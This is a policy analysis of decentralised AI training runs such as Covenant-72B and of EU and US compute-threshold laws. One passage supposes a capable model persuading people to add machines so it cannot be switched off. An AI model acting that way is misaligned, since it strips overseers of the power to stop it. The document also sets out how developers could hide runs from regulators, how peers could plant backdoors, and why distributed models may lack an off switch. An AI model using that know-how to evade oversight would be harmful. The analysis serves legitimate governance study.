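If an ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, 210 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, and that requirement falls threefold a year, decentralised runs would reach it in 4.9 years if they stayed the size of Covenant-72B. They would reach it in 2.4 years if they also tripled in size each year. Decentralised runs could therefore match today's frontier abilities within a few years while remaining far behind the newest models. Epoch AI likewise expects efficiency gains to keep them from trailing very far behind.

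The threefold rate is only an illustration, and the true rate could be lower for decentralised runs than for the leading companies. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improved training methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. A method that saves a leading company three-quarters of its compute might save a much smaller share in a run of Covenant-72B's size. Some methods may also require faster links between machines than the internet can provide.

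## What compute-based rules reach, and what they miss

Laws in the European Union, California and New York impose duties based on the amount of compute used to train an AI model. Covenant-72B, the largest open run so far, used about 21 times less compute than the threshold for the strictest EU duties and about 210 times less than the American threshold. A larger successor could exceed these thresholds, but the rules would work only if the law counts compute from machines in many places, an authority learns that the run exists, and someone is answerable for it.

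### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission can also put a model with less compute in this class if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline explains, but kept the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

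Lighter duties apply to all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The figure is only an indicator, so a model above it falls outside the rules if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and an unusually capable model below it can still qualify. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

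The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A few days earlier, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

California's SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Any developer of such a model must publish a basic report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic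 risks, apply only to developers whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million the year before.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so one peer in the state might bring a very large run within its scope. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version identified covered developers by their spending on compute. Lawmakers agreed to replace this with a $500 million revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

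Both state laws face some federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a light national standard (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### Adding up compute from many places

Scattering the machines does not lower a run's legal total in the EU. The European Commission gives providers two ways to calculate it, and the first works from the hardware:

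C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed and U the share of that speed they achieved. If the chips differ, the provider uses a weighted average for H. If their number changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. The formula does not depend on where the chips are or who owns them. The guidelines also cover models made by averaging several sets of weights, and include the compute used to produce all of them.

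Organisers of an open run would find this formula hard to apply because they would need to know how heavily each contributor's machine was used, and machines come and go throughout. The second method, the 6ND formula, needs only the number of parameters and tokens. Covenant AI had chosen the size of its model and set a token target, so it could have estimated the total compute without knowing who would join. The Commission expects providers to make an estimate before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

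The rules allow an estimate of training compute to be off by up to 30%. That is generous for a company training on its own machines, but the error for an open run can be larger if peers decide how much text to process. For the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter test of Gauntlet, the organisers could give only a range of 100 to 200 billion tokens, so an estimate of 150 billion could be off by a third. That run was far too small for the error to affect its legal status, but the same uncertainty near the 10²⁵ threshold would leave a model's status unclear.

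Another difficulty is whether to count the compute spent on rejected updates. In an average round, Covenant-72B's validator used 16.9 updates and rejected 7.5. The reported 1.1 trillion tokens roughly match the accepted updates alone, so counting the rejected ones too would raise the total by about 44%, from 4.8 × 10²³ to 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Rejected updates don't count toward the guidelines' 10²³ indicator, which includes only compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights. The 10²⁵ threshold covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't mention rejected updates there, but a provider that generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. The Commission could apply the same reasoning to rejected updates, although a copied or broken update contributes nothing.

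Under the EU rules, providers also need not count computation that machines repeat to save memory, so Pluralis-8B's EU total would probably be close to the formula's 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, not the higher measured figure. SB 53's definition has no such exclusion.

The treatment of synthetic data (text generated by a model) could matter much more. A provider that trains on private synthetic data must count the compute used to generate it, but data that anyone can access is exempt because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Open projects often publish what they make. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect has already run a decentralised project to generate synthetic data, and in INTELLECT-2 the machines that generated practice answers used four times as much compute as the machines that trained the model on them. If the Commission treats such answers as synthetic data, most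 of the compute in that stage would count only if the organisers kept the answers private.

In a contest like Teutonic-I, where each contestant improves on the current best model, the final model's total training compute may be unknown. The guidelines include the compute used to produce any weights a model starts from, so the total covers the training of every earlier champion in its line. Calculating it would require figures for about 200 successive champions from contestants who trained privately and may be anonymous.

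California's law also leaves it unclear who counts as the developer when many people supply the computing power. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, whoever supplied them, but a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. If 20 owners each supplied a twentieth, none would qualify alone, so there would be a frontier developer only if the organiser counted as having used the whole network.

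### Where the known runs fall

The table compares the main internet runs with the three thresholds. It also includes the total compute that Folding@home's volunteers could have reached in 100 days at their peak speed, and Grok 4 as an example of a frontier model.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | EU indicator, 10²³ | EU systemic risk, 10²⁵ | California and New York, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | 3 times below | 320 times below | 3,200 times below |
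| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 1.7 times below | 170 times below | 1,700 times below |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.9 times above | 34 times below | 340 times below |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8 times above | 21 times below | 210 times below |
| Folding@home, hypothetical | 2 × 10²⁵ | 200 times above | 2 times above | 5 times below |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 times above | 50 times above | 5 times above |

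The doubts about how to count compute would not change whether any actual run in this table crosses a threshold. Even if its rejected updates were counted, Covenant-72B's compute would be one-fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold.

Consilience is above the lower EU compute indicator but did worse on MMLU than INTELLECT-1, which is below it. The exceptions in the guidelines could exclude Consilience, since a model that cannot competently do a wide range of tasks is not general-purpose, whatever its compute.

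For Covenant-72B, being above 10²³ FLOP has modest consequences. Anyone who places it on the EU market as its provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also keep technical documentation, unless the model qualifies for an exemption for free and open-source releases. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

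These duties do not address sabotage or backdoors by peers. Meeting them also requires knowledge of the training data that may be unavailable in an open run, since peers can add their own text. The duties to evaluate the model and protect it against attack begin only at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute.

A volunteer run above that line would fall under rules written with a single company in mind. The AI Act calls for adequate cybersecurity for the model and, where appropriate, its physical infrastructure, which in an open run is strangers' computers. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes and transfers. Peers in a run like Covenant-72B need a full copy of the weights to take part, so the organisers could not meet such a rule by keeping the weights secret. They would have to check what peers send back, and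 nobody has shown that the existing checks stop backdoors at this scale.

SB 53 is also poorly suited to getting backdoors reported. It treats unauthorised modification of the weights as a critical safety incident only if death or injury results, so a developer that found a backdoor before anyone used it would not have to report it under that heading.

The revenue test further limits the reach of both American state laws. At the rental prices given earlier for Covenant-72B's hardware, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $560 million. But peers could pay most of this in the hope of earning tokens, and the organiser might have very little revenue. A volunteer project could therefore exceed California's compute threshold and still owe only the basic duties. The EU has no revenue condition, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $56 million at the same prices. If open runs returned to the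 20-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured up to 2025, one could reach 10²⁵ FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B.

### Open runs and hidden ones

An openly advertised volunteer run is easy to find because its organisers publish the software, the hardware requirements and usually the model's size to attract contributors. Covenant AI also released checkpoints and took part in a public blockchain network. An official with suitable hardware could join a permissionless run and download the updates. In a pipeline, the official would receive only one part of the model but would still learn roughly how large the run was.

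Finding the run does not identify its contributors, and even the organisers may not know many of them. Authorities can at least approach the organisers, since a company or an identifiable group has organised the main runs so far. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement giving their identity and to renew it at least every two years. A volunteer project with less than $500 million in revenue would not have to file one.

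The opposite case is a developer that owns or rents hardware in many places and wants to hide what it is doing. It needs no volunteers, so it has no reason to advertise. Kryś and colleagues call one form of this "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers so that none of them handles enough to attract attention. The total that counts under the law stays the same, but no single provider has the information to calculate it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could use scattered hardware to evade registration and monitoring.

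An earlier American rule shows how scattered hardware can fall outside a limit on individual sites. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and set a separate threshold for computing clusters. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At 30% of that speed, such a cluster would take about 39 days to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, so the two thresholds matched reasonably well for centralised training.

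But a volunteer network met no part of the cluster definition. Covenant's peers were in different places with far slower links, and even Epoch AI's generous estimate of the whole network's speed is about 110 times too low to qualify. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents the case that governments can still find the developers who matter most. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears of losing track of frontier training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models, even when they split the work between sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already collect data on how customers use their machines and networks. Anyone building such capacity in secret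 would also need several large sites and probably a lot of fibre-optic cable between them.

This is a good argument about frontier runs, because splitting a run between sites does not make it cheaper. The argument is weaker for smaller runs. The largest model trained with DiLoCo that the article could cite had 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since been trained without new cables, though with a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. A cloud provider would also have had little reason to notice a Covenant peer, since renting eight chips for three months is not unusual.

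The article also cautions that large sites and fast links, which make a run visible, may become less necessary as developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges between machines than pretraining. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this was highly uncertain.

For cloud computing, Kryś and colleagues suggest looking for groups of machines that exchange large amounts of data with one another. A single provider would see only part of this pattern, so providers would have to share information. Methods such as DiLoCo make the pattern harder to detect because the machines rarely communicate. Kryś and colleagues thought work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

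### Whether thresholds still make sense

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds will probably fail as a lasting basis for regulation. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers, including small ones. Lawmakers could raise the threshold to spare them, but developers also learn to get the same abilities from less compute, so a higher threshold could miss capable models. Ball notes that 8-billion-parameter models matched GPT-4 on some important benchmarks within 18 months. Training compute becomes an even weaker guide to ability when models improve by reasoning for longer as they answer.

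Decentralised training is a newer part of Ball's argument. Ball mostly means training across several data centres, and considers training on millions of home devices unlikely. A developer who divides a run between sites can avoid a threshold on what one customer does at one facility, but not a threshold on the model's total compute. Ball's objection is mainly to facility-level rules, including proposals that data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough compute for a large model. If the limit were published, a developer would know exactly how much to buy from each supplier.

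Events in Europe support Ball's first point. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models could pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission describes the threshold as under review on its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page. Raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would relieve many companies and also put Covenant-72B's training compute a factor of 210 below the threshold, instead of 21.

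Heim and colleagues have defended thresholds in a more limited role, as a first filter. Compute is easy to measure and developers can estimate it before training, so regulators can use it to pick out the models that deserve a closer look with little effort. Other evidence, such as capability tests, should then decide how to treat those models. A threshold used this way can be fairly inaccurate and still be useful.

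The EU's rules allow exceptions to their compute threshold. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California's SB 53 has a fixed definition of a frontier model, but from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change it. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Outsiders can do this fairly well for open runs, because anyone can count the parameters of a published model, and a public record of accepted updates would allow a rough estimate of the training tokens.

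A rule whose threshold rises with the frontier can also miss dangerous models that lag behind it. Under the EU's definition, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. If volunteers trained a model in a few years that matched today's best, it could be as dangerous as those models are now, but it would probably not be among the most advanced by then. In its SB 53 findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

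Kryś and colleagues treat this spread of capabilities as a separate problem from evasion. They expect the spread to matter more if companies stop releasing their models' weights, since decentralised projects might then be one of the few remaining sources of powerful open models. They propose judging such projects by marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. If volunteer models stay well behind and society has time to build defences, governments may not need to intervene.

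Ball and Kryś et al. give similar advice about models behind the frontier, which is to prepare for widely available AI. They differ more on the frontier. Kryś et al. expect the largest companies to keep their lead because they can adopt any method that works for decentralised projects, and they think export controls on chips will remain useful. The evidence so far favours keeping thresholds for those companies. For volunteer runs, the main weakness of the current thresholds is that they are far above the compute used in any volunteer run so far. Scattered hardware would become the larger problem if regulators relied on finding big data centres.

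### The remedies and what they would cost open projects

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends countering hidden training runs with chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and limits on the compute and memory of clusters. All four target developers that conceal their hardware, but some would also burden people who contribute openly.

Chip tracking means keeping records of who owns advanced chips and perhaps where they are. Such records would be manageable for the few companies that buy data-centre chips in large numbers. Covenant's peers used data-centre chips too, so small operators and the firms that rent to them would also have to register. Consumer hardware is much harder to track. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues, and a register of such cards would include many private people who had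 only volunteered. Leaving consumer cards out would protect their owners' privacy, but the register would miss more than half the contributor machines in Pluralis-8B.

A rule requiring owners to register any cluster above a certain speed or amount of memory has a similar trade-off. A high limit would cover a few dozen large sites and no volunteers. A limit low enough to cover a Covenant peer with eight chips would also cover ordinary servers in universities and small companies. By Epoch AI's count, the world's AI chips would fill about two million such servers, and a regulator with 36 evaluators could not examine that many registrations. No plausible limit would cover the 16 GB gaming cards that Pluralis accepted for Node0-7.5B.

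Forensic accounting would look for unexplained spending on chips, electricity and rented machines. It works best for large hidden runs, because hundreds of millions of dollars in payments are hard to conceal. Open runs that pay in tokens already leave a public record of payments, but the record identifies accounts rather than people. Investigators would need to link the accounts to their owners, perhaps by requiring organisers or token exchanges to collect identity documents. Identity checks would also make it harder for one attacker to pose as many peers, so organisers might want some checks for their own protection. However, strangers could no longer contribute anonymously.

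Relying on whistleblowers would burden open projects least. A large secret run needs engineers, suppliers and managers, any of whom might report it. SB 53 provides for reports from "covered employees", a term that may not include a volunteer with no employer. Extending protection to contributors would add little burden. A public run's existence is already known, but contributors might report that an organiser had ignored signs of tampering.

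A simpler measure for open runs would require the organiser to declare the model's size, planned training tokens and expected compute before training starts. The EU already requires a similar notification above 10²⁵ FLOP. A lower threshold would add little work, because organisers of open runs already publish much of this information, and individual peers would not have to register. The rule would not catch a developer determined to hide a run, and it would work only if the law made clear who had to file the declaration.

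## Who answers for a shared model, and who can stop its training

Most AI companies write the training software, pay for the chips, choose the data and release the model themselves, so a regulator knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. A volunteer training run divides this work among several parties, some of them anonymous. Covenant-72B is a useful test case because its developers documented the run in detail and later fell out publicly with a co-founder of the blockchain network they had used.

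### Who controlled what in Covenant-72B

Covenant AI made most of the decisions that shaped the model. According to Lidin and colleagues, the team designed the architecture, chose and hosted the training text, and changed the learning rates during the run. It then produced a chat version by fine-tuning the model, outside the volunteer network, on 14.8 billion tokens it chose. This fine-tuning used only 1.3% as much text as pretraining but had a large effect on how the chat version responds to users.

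The validator decided whose updates entered the model each round, using Gauntlet, software that Clark says Covenant developed. Covenant and the network were less clearly separate than this suggests, because Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, and Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, both helped write the 2025 paper on Gauntlet.

Peers controlled their own machines and, in practice, the text they trained on. They exchanged updates through storage accounts at a single company, Cloudflare. Bittensor registered the participants and issued their rewards, under rules that a small group of keyholders could change.

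The table compares these parties with the legal definitions in the EU and California. The last column is for a hypothetical run large enough for California's law to apply, because Covenant-72B was far too small.

| Party | What it controlled | Provider in the EU? | Frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI | Software, data, settings, fine-tuning and release | Yes, if it offered the model there | Probably |
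| Operator of the validator | Which updates entered the model | Not for this work alone | Not for this work alone |
| Peers | Their machines and updates | Probably not individually | Only a peer that supplied enough compute by itself |
| Bittensor's keyholders | Network rules, including rewards | Probably not | Probably not |
| Cloudflare | Storage for the updates | No | No |
| A company that fine-tunes the released model | Its own version | Only after a very large modification | Only if it used enough compute |

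### How well the legal definitions fit

The EU's AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. Covenant AI organised the training and published the weights under its own name, so it fits this definition well. The company would struggle to argue that the peers were the real developers, because the definition also covers anyone who has a model developed.

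Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model made by a consortium is usually the coordinator, although it may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. If a run had no coordinator, the Commission could probably call the whole group the provider, but collecting documents or a fine from dozens of anonymous accounts would be harder.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rough test, a company becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Covenant's own fine-tuning used little more than 1% of that compute, so an outside company could change the model's behaviour just as much without becoming a provider under this test.

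The provider is less clear for the contest that replaced Covenant's run. Dendrite Holdings published the winning model, Teutonic-I, under its own name, which suggests that Dendrite is the provider. But the company would have to show that it developed the model or had it developed, and the contestants hold most of the information a regulator might want.

California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, instead covers a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power. Covenant clearly initiated its run, but it is less certain that it "used" the peers' chips. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the law's main targets as developers who "harness" extraordinary amounts of compute, which fits an organiser who directs other people's machines, though a bill analysis has less authority than the law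 itself.

A change of organiser during training could create a gap in who counts as a frontier developer. For example, one group might start a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and leave after 0.9 × 10²⁶, and a second group might complete the remaining 0.6 × 10²⁶. The finished model is over the threshold of 10²⁶, but neither group used that much. The first group still counts as a frontier developer because it intended to use the full amount. On a literal reading, the second group does not, even though it releases the model.

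SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, but excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. Sending the weights to peers during training therefore probably does not count as deployment, even though each peer in a run like Covenant's receives a complete, usable copy. Publishing checkpoints under the permissive Apache licence, as Covenant did, would count.

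### Two court rulings on decentralised bodies

Courts have already dealt with people who hand a service over to a blockchain and say that nobody runs it. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the American derivatives regulator sued a group of token holders who governed a trading platform by vote, after the company that built it had transferred control to them. A federal court in California held in 2023 that the group was an unincorporated association and a "person" under commodities trading law. It fined the group about $640,000 and ordered it to shut down its website. Nobody appeared to defend the group, so the judgment is a weak test of the arguments against holding it liable.

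The ruling suggests that an organisation can be liable without being registered as a company. This may soon matter for Bittensor, whose foundation plans to dissolve, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Peers who only rent out computing power are in a different position from token holders who vote on how a service operates.

The other ruling concerned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. The US Treasury had sanctioned it, including programs that nobody could alter or remove from the blockchain. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that these programs were not property, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury therefore had no power to block them under the sanctions law it had used.

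Covenant-72B's training run was unlike those programs, because its organisers, the validator's operator and Bittensor's keyholders could all change how it ran. Finished weights that thousands of people have downloaded are more like those programs, because nobody can recall them. Neither ruling dealt with AI models, and each depended on the wording of a particular statute.

### The dispute between Covenant AI and Bittensor's co-founder

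On 9 April 2026, about a month after the model's release, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor. The company ran three of the network's subnets, separate projects that compete for newly issued tokens. Dare called the network's governance "decentralization theatre" and said that Steeves effectively controlled the three people who approve upgrades, The Block reported.

Dare also accused Steeves of suspending token rewards to Covenant's subnets, taking away the team's power to moderate its community channels, and declaring its infrastructure obsolete without consulting anyone. Dare further alleged that Steeves timed large, visible token sales to pressure the company during disagreements.

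Steeves disputed the accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Steeves claimed to have no power to suspend rewards, and to have sold some tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets were not running. The sales came to less than 1% of what Steeves had invested in Dare's teams. Steeves admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called honest criticism, and claimed not to know what the infrastructure complaint referred to. Steeves did not answer the broader charge about control of the network.

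The two accounts of the rewards conflict less than they seem to. Steeves acknowledged that the sales had changed the subnets' rewards, in the same way as anyone else's trades. Under Bittensor's rules, trading in a subnet's token affected how much the subnet earned, so a large investor could reduce a project's income without any special privilege, and Dare could experience this as punishment.

Bittensor's own documents support the structural part of Dare's complaint. Its *Governance* page says that any two of three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation are enough to authorize upgrades and other privileged operations, and that token holders have no vote on the blockchain. Bittensor's developer documentation calls this a "centralized model" that helped get the network started. These documents don't establish that Steeves controlled the keyholders or used them against Covenant.

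The keyholders' power also makes Steeves's denial less reassuring. Even if no individual can suspend a subnet's rewards, an upgrade can change the rules that determine them. Bittensor's *Releases* page lists a July 2026 upgrade under which idle subnets stop earning. TAO Daily reports that Steeves also plans a system that would let selected members vote to cut off subnets that clearly abuse the network. That might be a sensible safeguard, but it would formally create much the same power that Dare complained about.

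Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, the three keyholders would vote on each proposal first. A second body of at most 32 voters, drawn from large token holders and owners of successful subnets, could then cancel it with 51% of the vote. Otherwise, it would take effect automatically. Bittensor's list of upgrades up to October 2026 does not include this system's launch.

Both sides had money at stake. Dare sold tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, which cites blockchain records. The day after the announcement, The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* had described the alleged sale as unverified. Steeves had invested heavily in a network whose value depends partly on people believing it is decentralised.

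TAO Daily also quotes the owner of another subnet, who claims that Steeves built the first version of Covenant's training subnet and gave Dare its owner key for free. If this is right, Steeves transferred control of the subnet by handing over a single key, and the peers who supplied the computing power had no say.

Nobody in the dispute alleged tampering with Covenant-72B's weights, and the model was already finished. But a similar dispute during training could make the run less secure. If rewards were cut, honest peers who came for the money might leave, while attackers, who have other reasons to take part, would likely stay longest. If two of 17 peers were attackers and ten honest peers left, the attackers' share of the updates would rise from 12% to 29%.

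After Covenant left, other participants restarted all three of its subnets from the open-source code without a central operator, according to BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers. Bittensor then made ownership of a subnet depend on how many tokens someone commits to it for a long period. According to BlockEden.xyz, Dare had reportedly drafted the original proposal for this change before leaving.

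This rule makes a sudden exit more expensive for an owner. It also lets someone else take over a subnet by locking up enough tokens, and the threshold was 18% after an August 2026 upgrade. A rich attacker could therefore try to buy the organiser's position in a training run instead of trying to get bad updates past the validator.

### The argument that there would be no off switch

A company can stop its own training run by switching off its machines. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that this might be impossible for a model that belongs to a large network of paid contributors. The model would keep running as long as the remaining machines could hold it. Contributors who earned money from it would be reluctant to leave, and their profits would attract newcomers. A very capable model might also persuade people to add more machines.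 Long favours this kind of training but considers the potential inability to stop it the most serious long-term risk.

Kryś and colleagues also worry that governments might have nowhere to intervene in a network whose peers coordinate directly with one another. They point out that even a model with public weights usually needs specialised data-centre hardware to run on a large scale, which gives governments a place to intervene. They distinguish between a network that depends on one server to synchronise the model and one that depends on an organisation to manage the machines. A run has an obvious off switch unless it avoids both kinds of dependence.

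How hard a model is to destroy also depends on how the network stores it. Suppose the authorities disconnect each machine with probability r, independently of the others. If N peers each hold the full model, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − rᴺ

If the network instead splits the model into s stages, with n copies of each, the model survives only if every stage does. The chance of that is

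(1 − rⁿ)ˢ

The table compares two setups. In the first, 17 peers each hold a full copy of the model, as in an average Covenant-72B round. The second is a simplified version of Pluralis-8B, with seven stages of 12 machines each.

| Chance of disconnecting each machine | Model survives with 17 full copies | Model survives with 7 stages of 12 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 98% | 61% |
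| 90% | 83% | 10% |
| 95% | 58% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 16% | Practically zero |

A split model is easier to destroy than an unsplit one, even though it occupies 84 machines in this example instead of 17. Disconnecting a random half of the machines would almost certainly fail to destroy either model. This calculation assumes that the disconnections happen at once and that nobody has a backup. If the authorities act slowly, the surviving machines can pass their layers to new ones.

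### Who could have stopped the actual runs

The runs so far would have been much easier to stop. Pluralis owned every machine in the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B, so it could have stopped the training by itself. In Covenant-72B, the validator's operator could have stopped selecting updates, Cloudflare could have closed the storage accounts, and Covenant could have stopped supplying prepared text. Bittensor's keyholders could have changed the reward rules, after which many peers would probably have left.

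Bittensor's operators have stopped the whole blockchain at least once. In July 2024 a thief used a malicious software package to steal about $8 million in tokens. Bittensor's foundation noticed unusual transfers and 15 minutes later cut off access to the blockchain, which halted all transactions, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024). No transactions had gone through for about 35 hours when the article appeared.

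A similar halt would have interrupted registration and payments for Covenant-72B. It might not have stopped the training, because the updates passed through Cloudflare and the peers already had the software and the weights.

The main weakness of all these control points is that they can interrupt a run but cannot prevent the peers from resuming it. Each Covenant peer had a complete copy of the model, and the code was public. A determined group could have appointed a new validator, moved to another storage company and restarted from the latest weights. The restart of Covenant's subnets in April suggests that this kind of recovery is realistic, although the group that took over its training subnet later switched to a different kind of training. Peers resuming the original run would also have needed money to pay for the chips, and losing Bittensor's rewards might have been a bigger obstacle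 than losing Cloudflare.

The off switches may also disappear over time. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* describes a plan to spread the machines that run the blockchain across several organisations, partly to make it harder to shut down. This would protect users from arbitrary decisions by the foundation, but it would also remove the power the foundation used in 2024 to limit a theft.

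Long suggests that if a network has no operator, outsiders who consider a run dangerous could, in an emergency, join it and send bad updates until training fails. This would be possible if the network checked only some of the work and relied on deposits to discourage cheating, because a government could afford to lose the deposits. It would not work if the network checked all the work reliably and with little computation, because the checks that stop saboteurs would also stop a government with a good reason to end the run.

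Even against a weakly defended network, the government might have to repeat the attack indefinitely, because the peers could return to an earlier checkpoint, ban the accounts responsible and continue training. The attack would also not affect a finished model, which no longer accepts updates once it is in use. Long's most worrying scenario involves a capable model that is already running.

### Models that nobody can copy

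Long proposes that no participant should ever hold the full model. People who helped train it would receive transferable credentials to use it, and the network would answer their requests without revealing the weights. The purpose is mainly commercial. If anyone could copy the model, a company with a cheaper data centre could offer the same service, and the contributors' credentials would lose their value.

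Long's definition requires that no person or group be able to extract a usable copy of the model with less computing power than retraining it would take. Splitting the layers among peers does not meet this requirement, because the peers can combine their pieces. In Pluralis-8B, Pluralis alone had machines in every stage and could have assembled the whole model.

An outsider might manage it too if the company opened every stage. Suppose an attacker owns a share a of the machines, the network places them at random, and each of s stages has n machines. The chance of having at least one machine in every stage is about

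(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)ˢ

With seven stages of 12 machines each, an attacker with 10% of the machines would have a 10% chance of seeing every stage, and one with 20% would have a 61% chance. An attacker could improve its chances by leaving and rejoining until it had seen them all, but pieces collected at different times might not fit together well because the weights keep changing.

If someone did build a model that nobody could extract, Long expects it would limit misuse, because nobody could take the weights away and remove the safeguards. Changes would need the agreement of the people who govern the network. The model would also be harder to inspect, since researchers looking for a backdoor would have to rely on the network's answers. Covenant-72B's weights, by contrast, are open for anyone to examine but can't be withdrawn.

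### Whether open runs are easier to audit

Defenders of decentralised training argue that it is safer because much of it happens in public. Covenant-72B's blockchain record, training method, data sources and intermediate checkpoints are public, and the leading AI companies rarely release anything comparable. An outside researcher who found a suspicious behaviour in the model could at least compare checkpoints to narrow down when it arose.

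Long goes further and argues that public data and algorithms would remove the "entire risk category" of secretly poisoned models. The attack experiments do not support this, because peers can add their own text and the official text may itself be poisoned.

Developers can also be transparent without using volunteers, as the Marin project's openly documented run shows. A centralised developer that publishes its data, code and checkpoints gives auditors almost everything an open run can, without letting in strangers who might tamper with the model. The advantage of an open run is that its organisers need to publish much of this information to attract contributors, whereas a company can stop publishing it.

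### Whether shared ownership limits concentrated power

The stronger argument for decentralisation is that it could keep a few companies from controlling AI. Kryś and colleagues see cheap, collectively owned models as one way to prevent people and countries from losing economic and political power to those companies. Long gives the example of AI tutors. If most students learned from a handful of models, the companies behind them could shape how a generation thinks about contested subjects, including the power of large companies. Smaller countries that could not afford their own frontier models might contribute to a shared one and gain some influence over its design.

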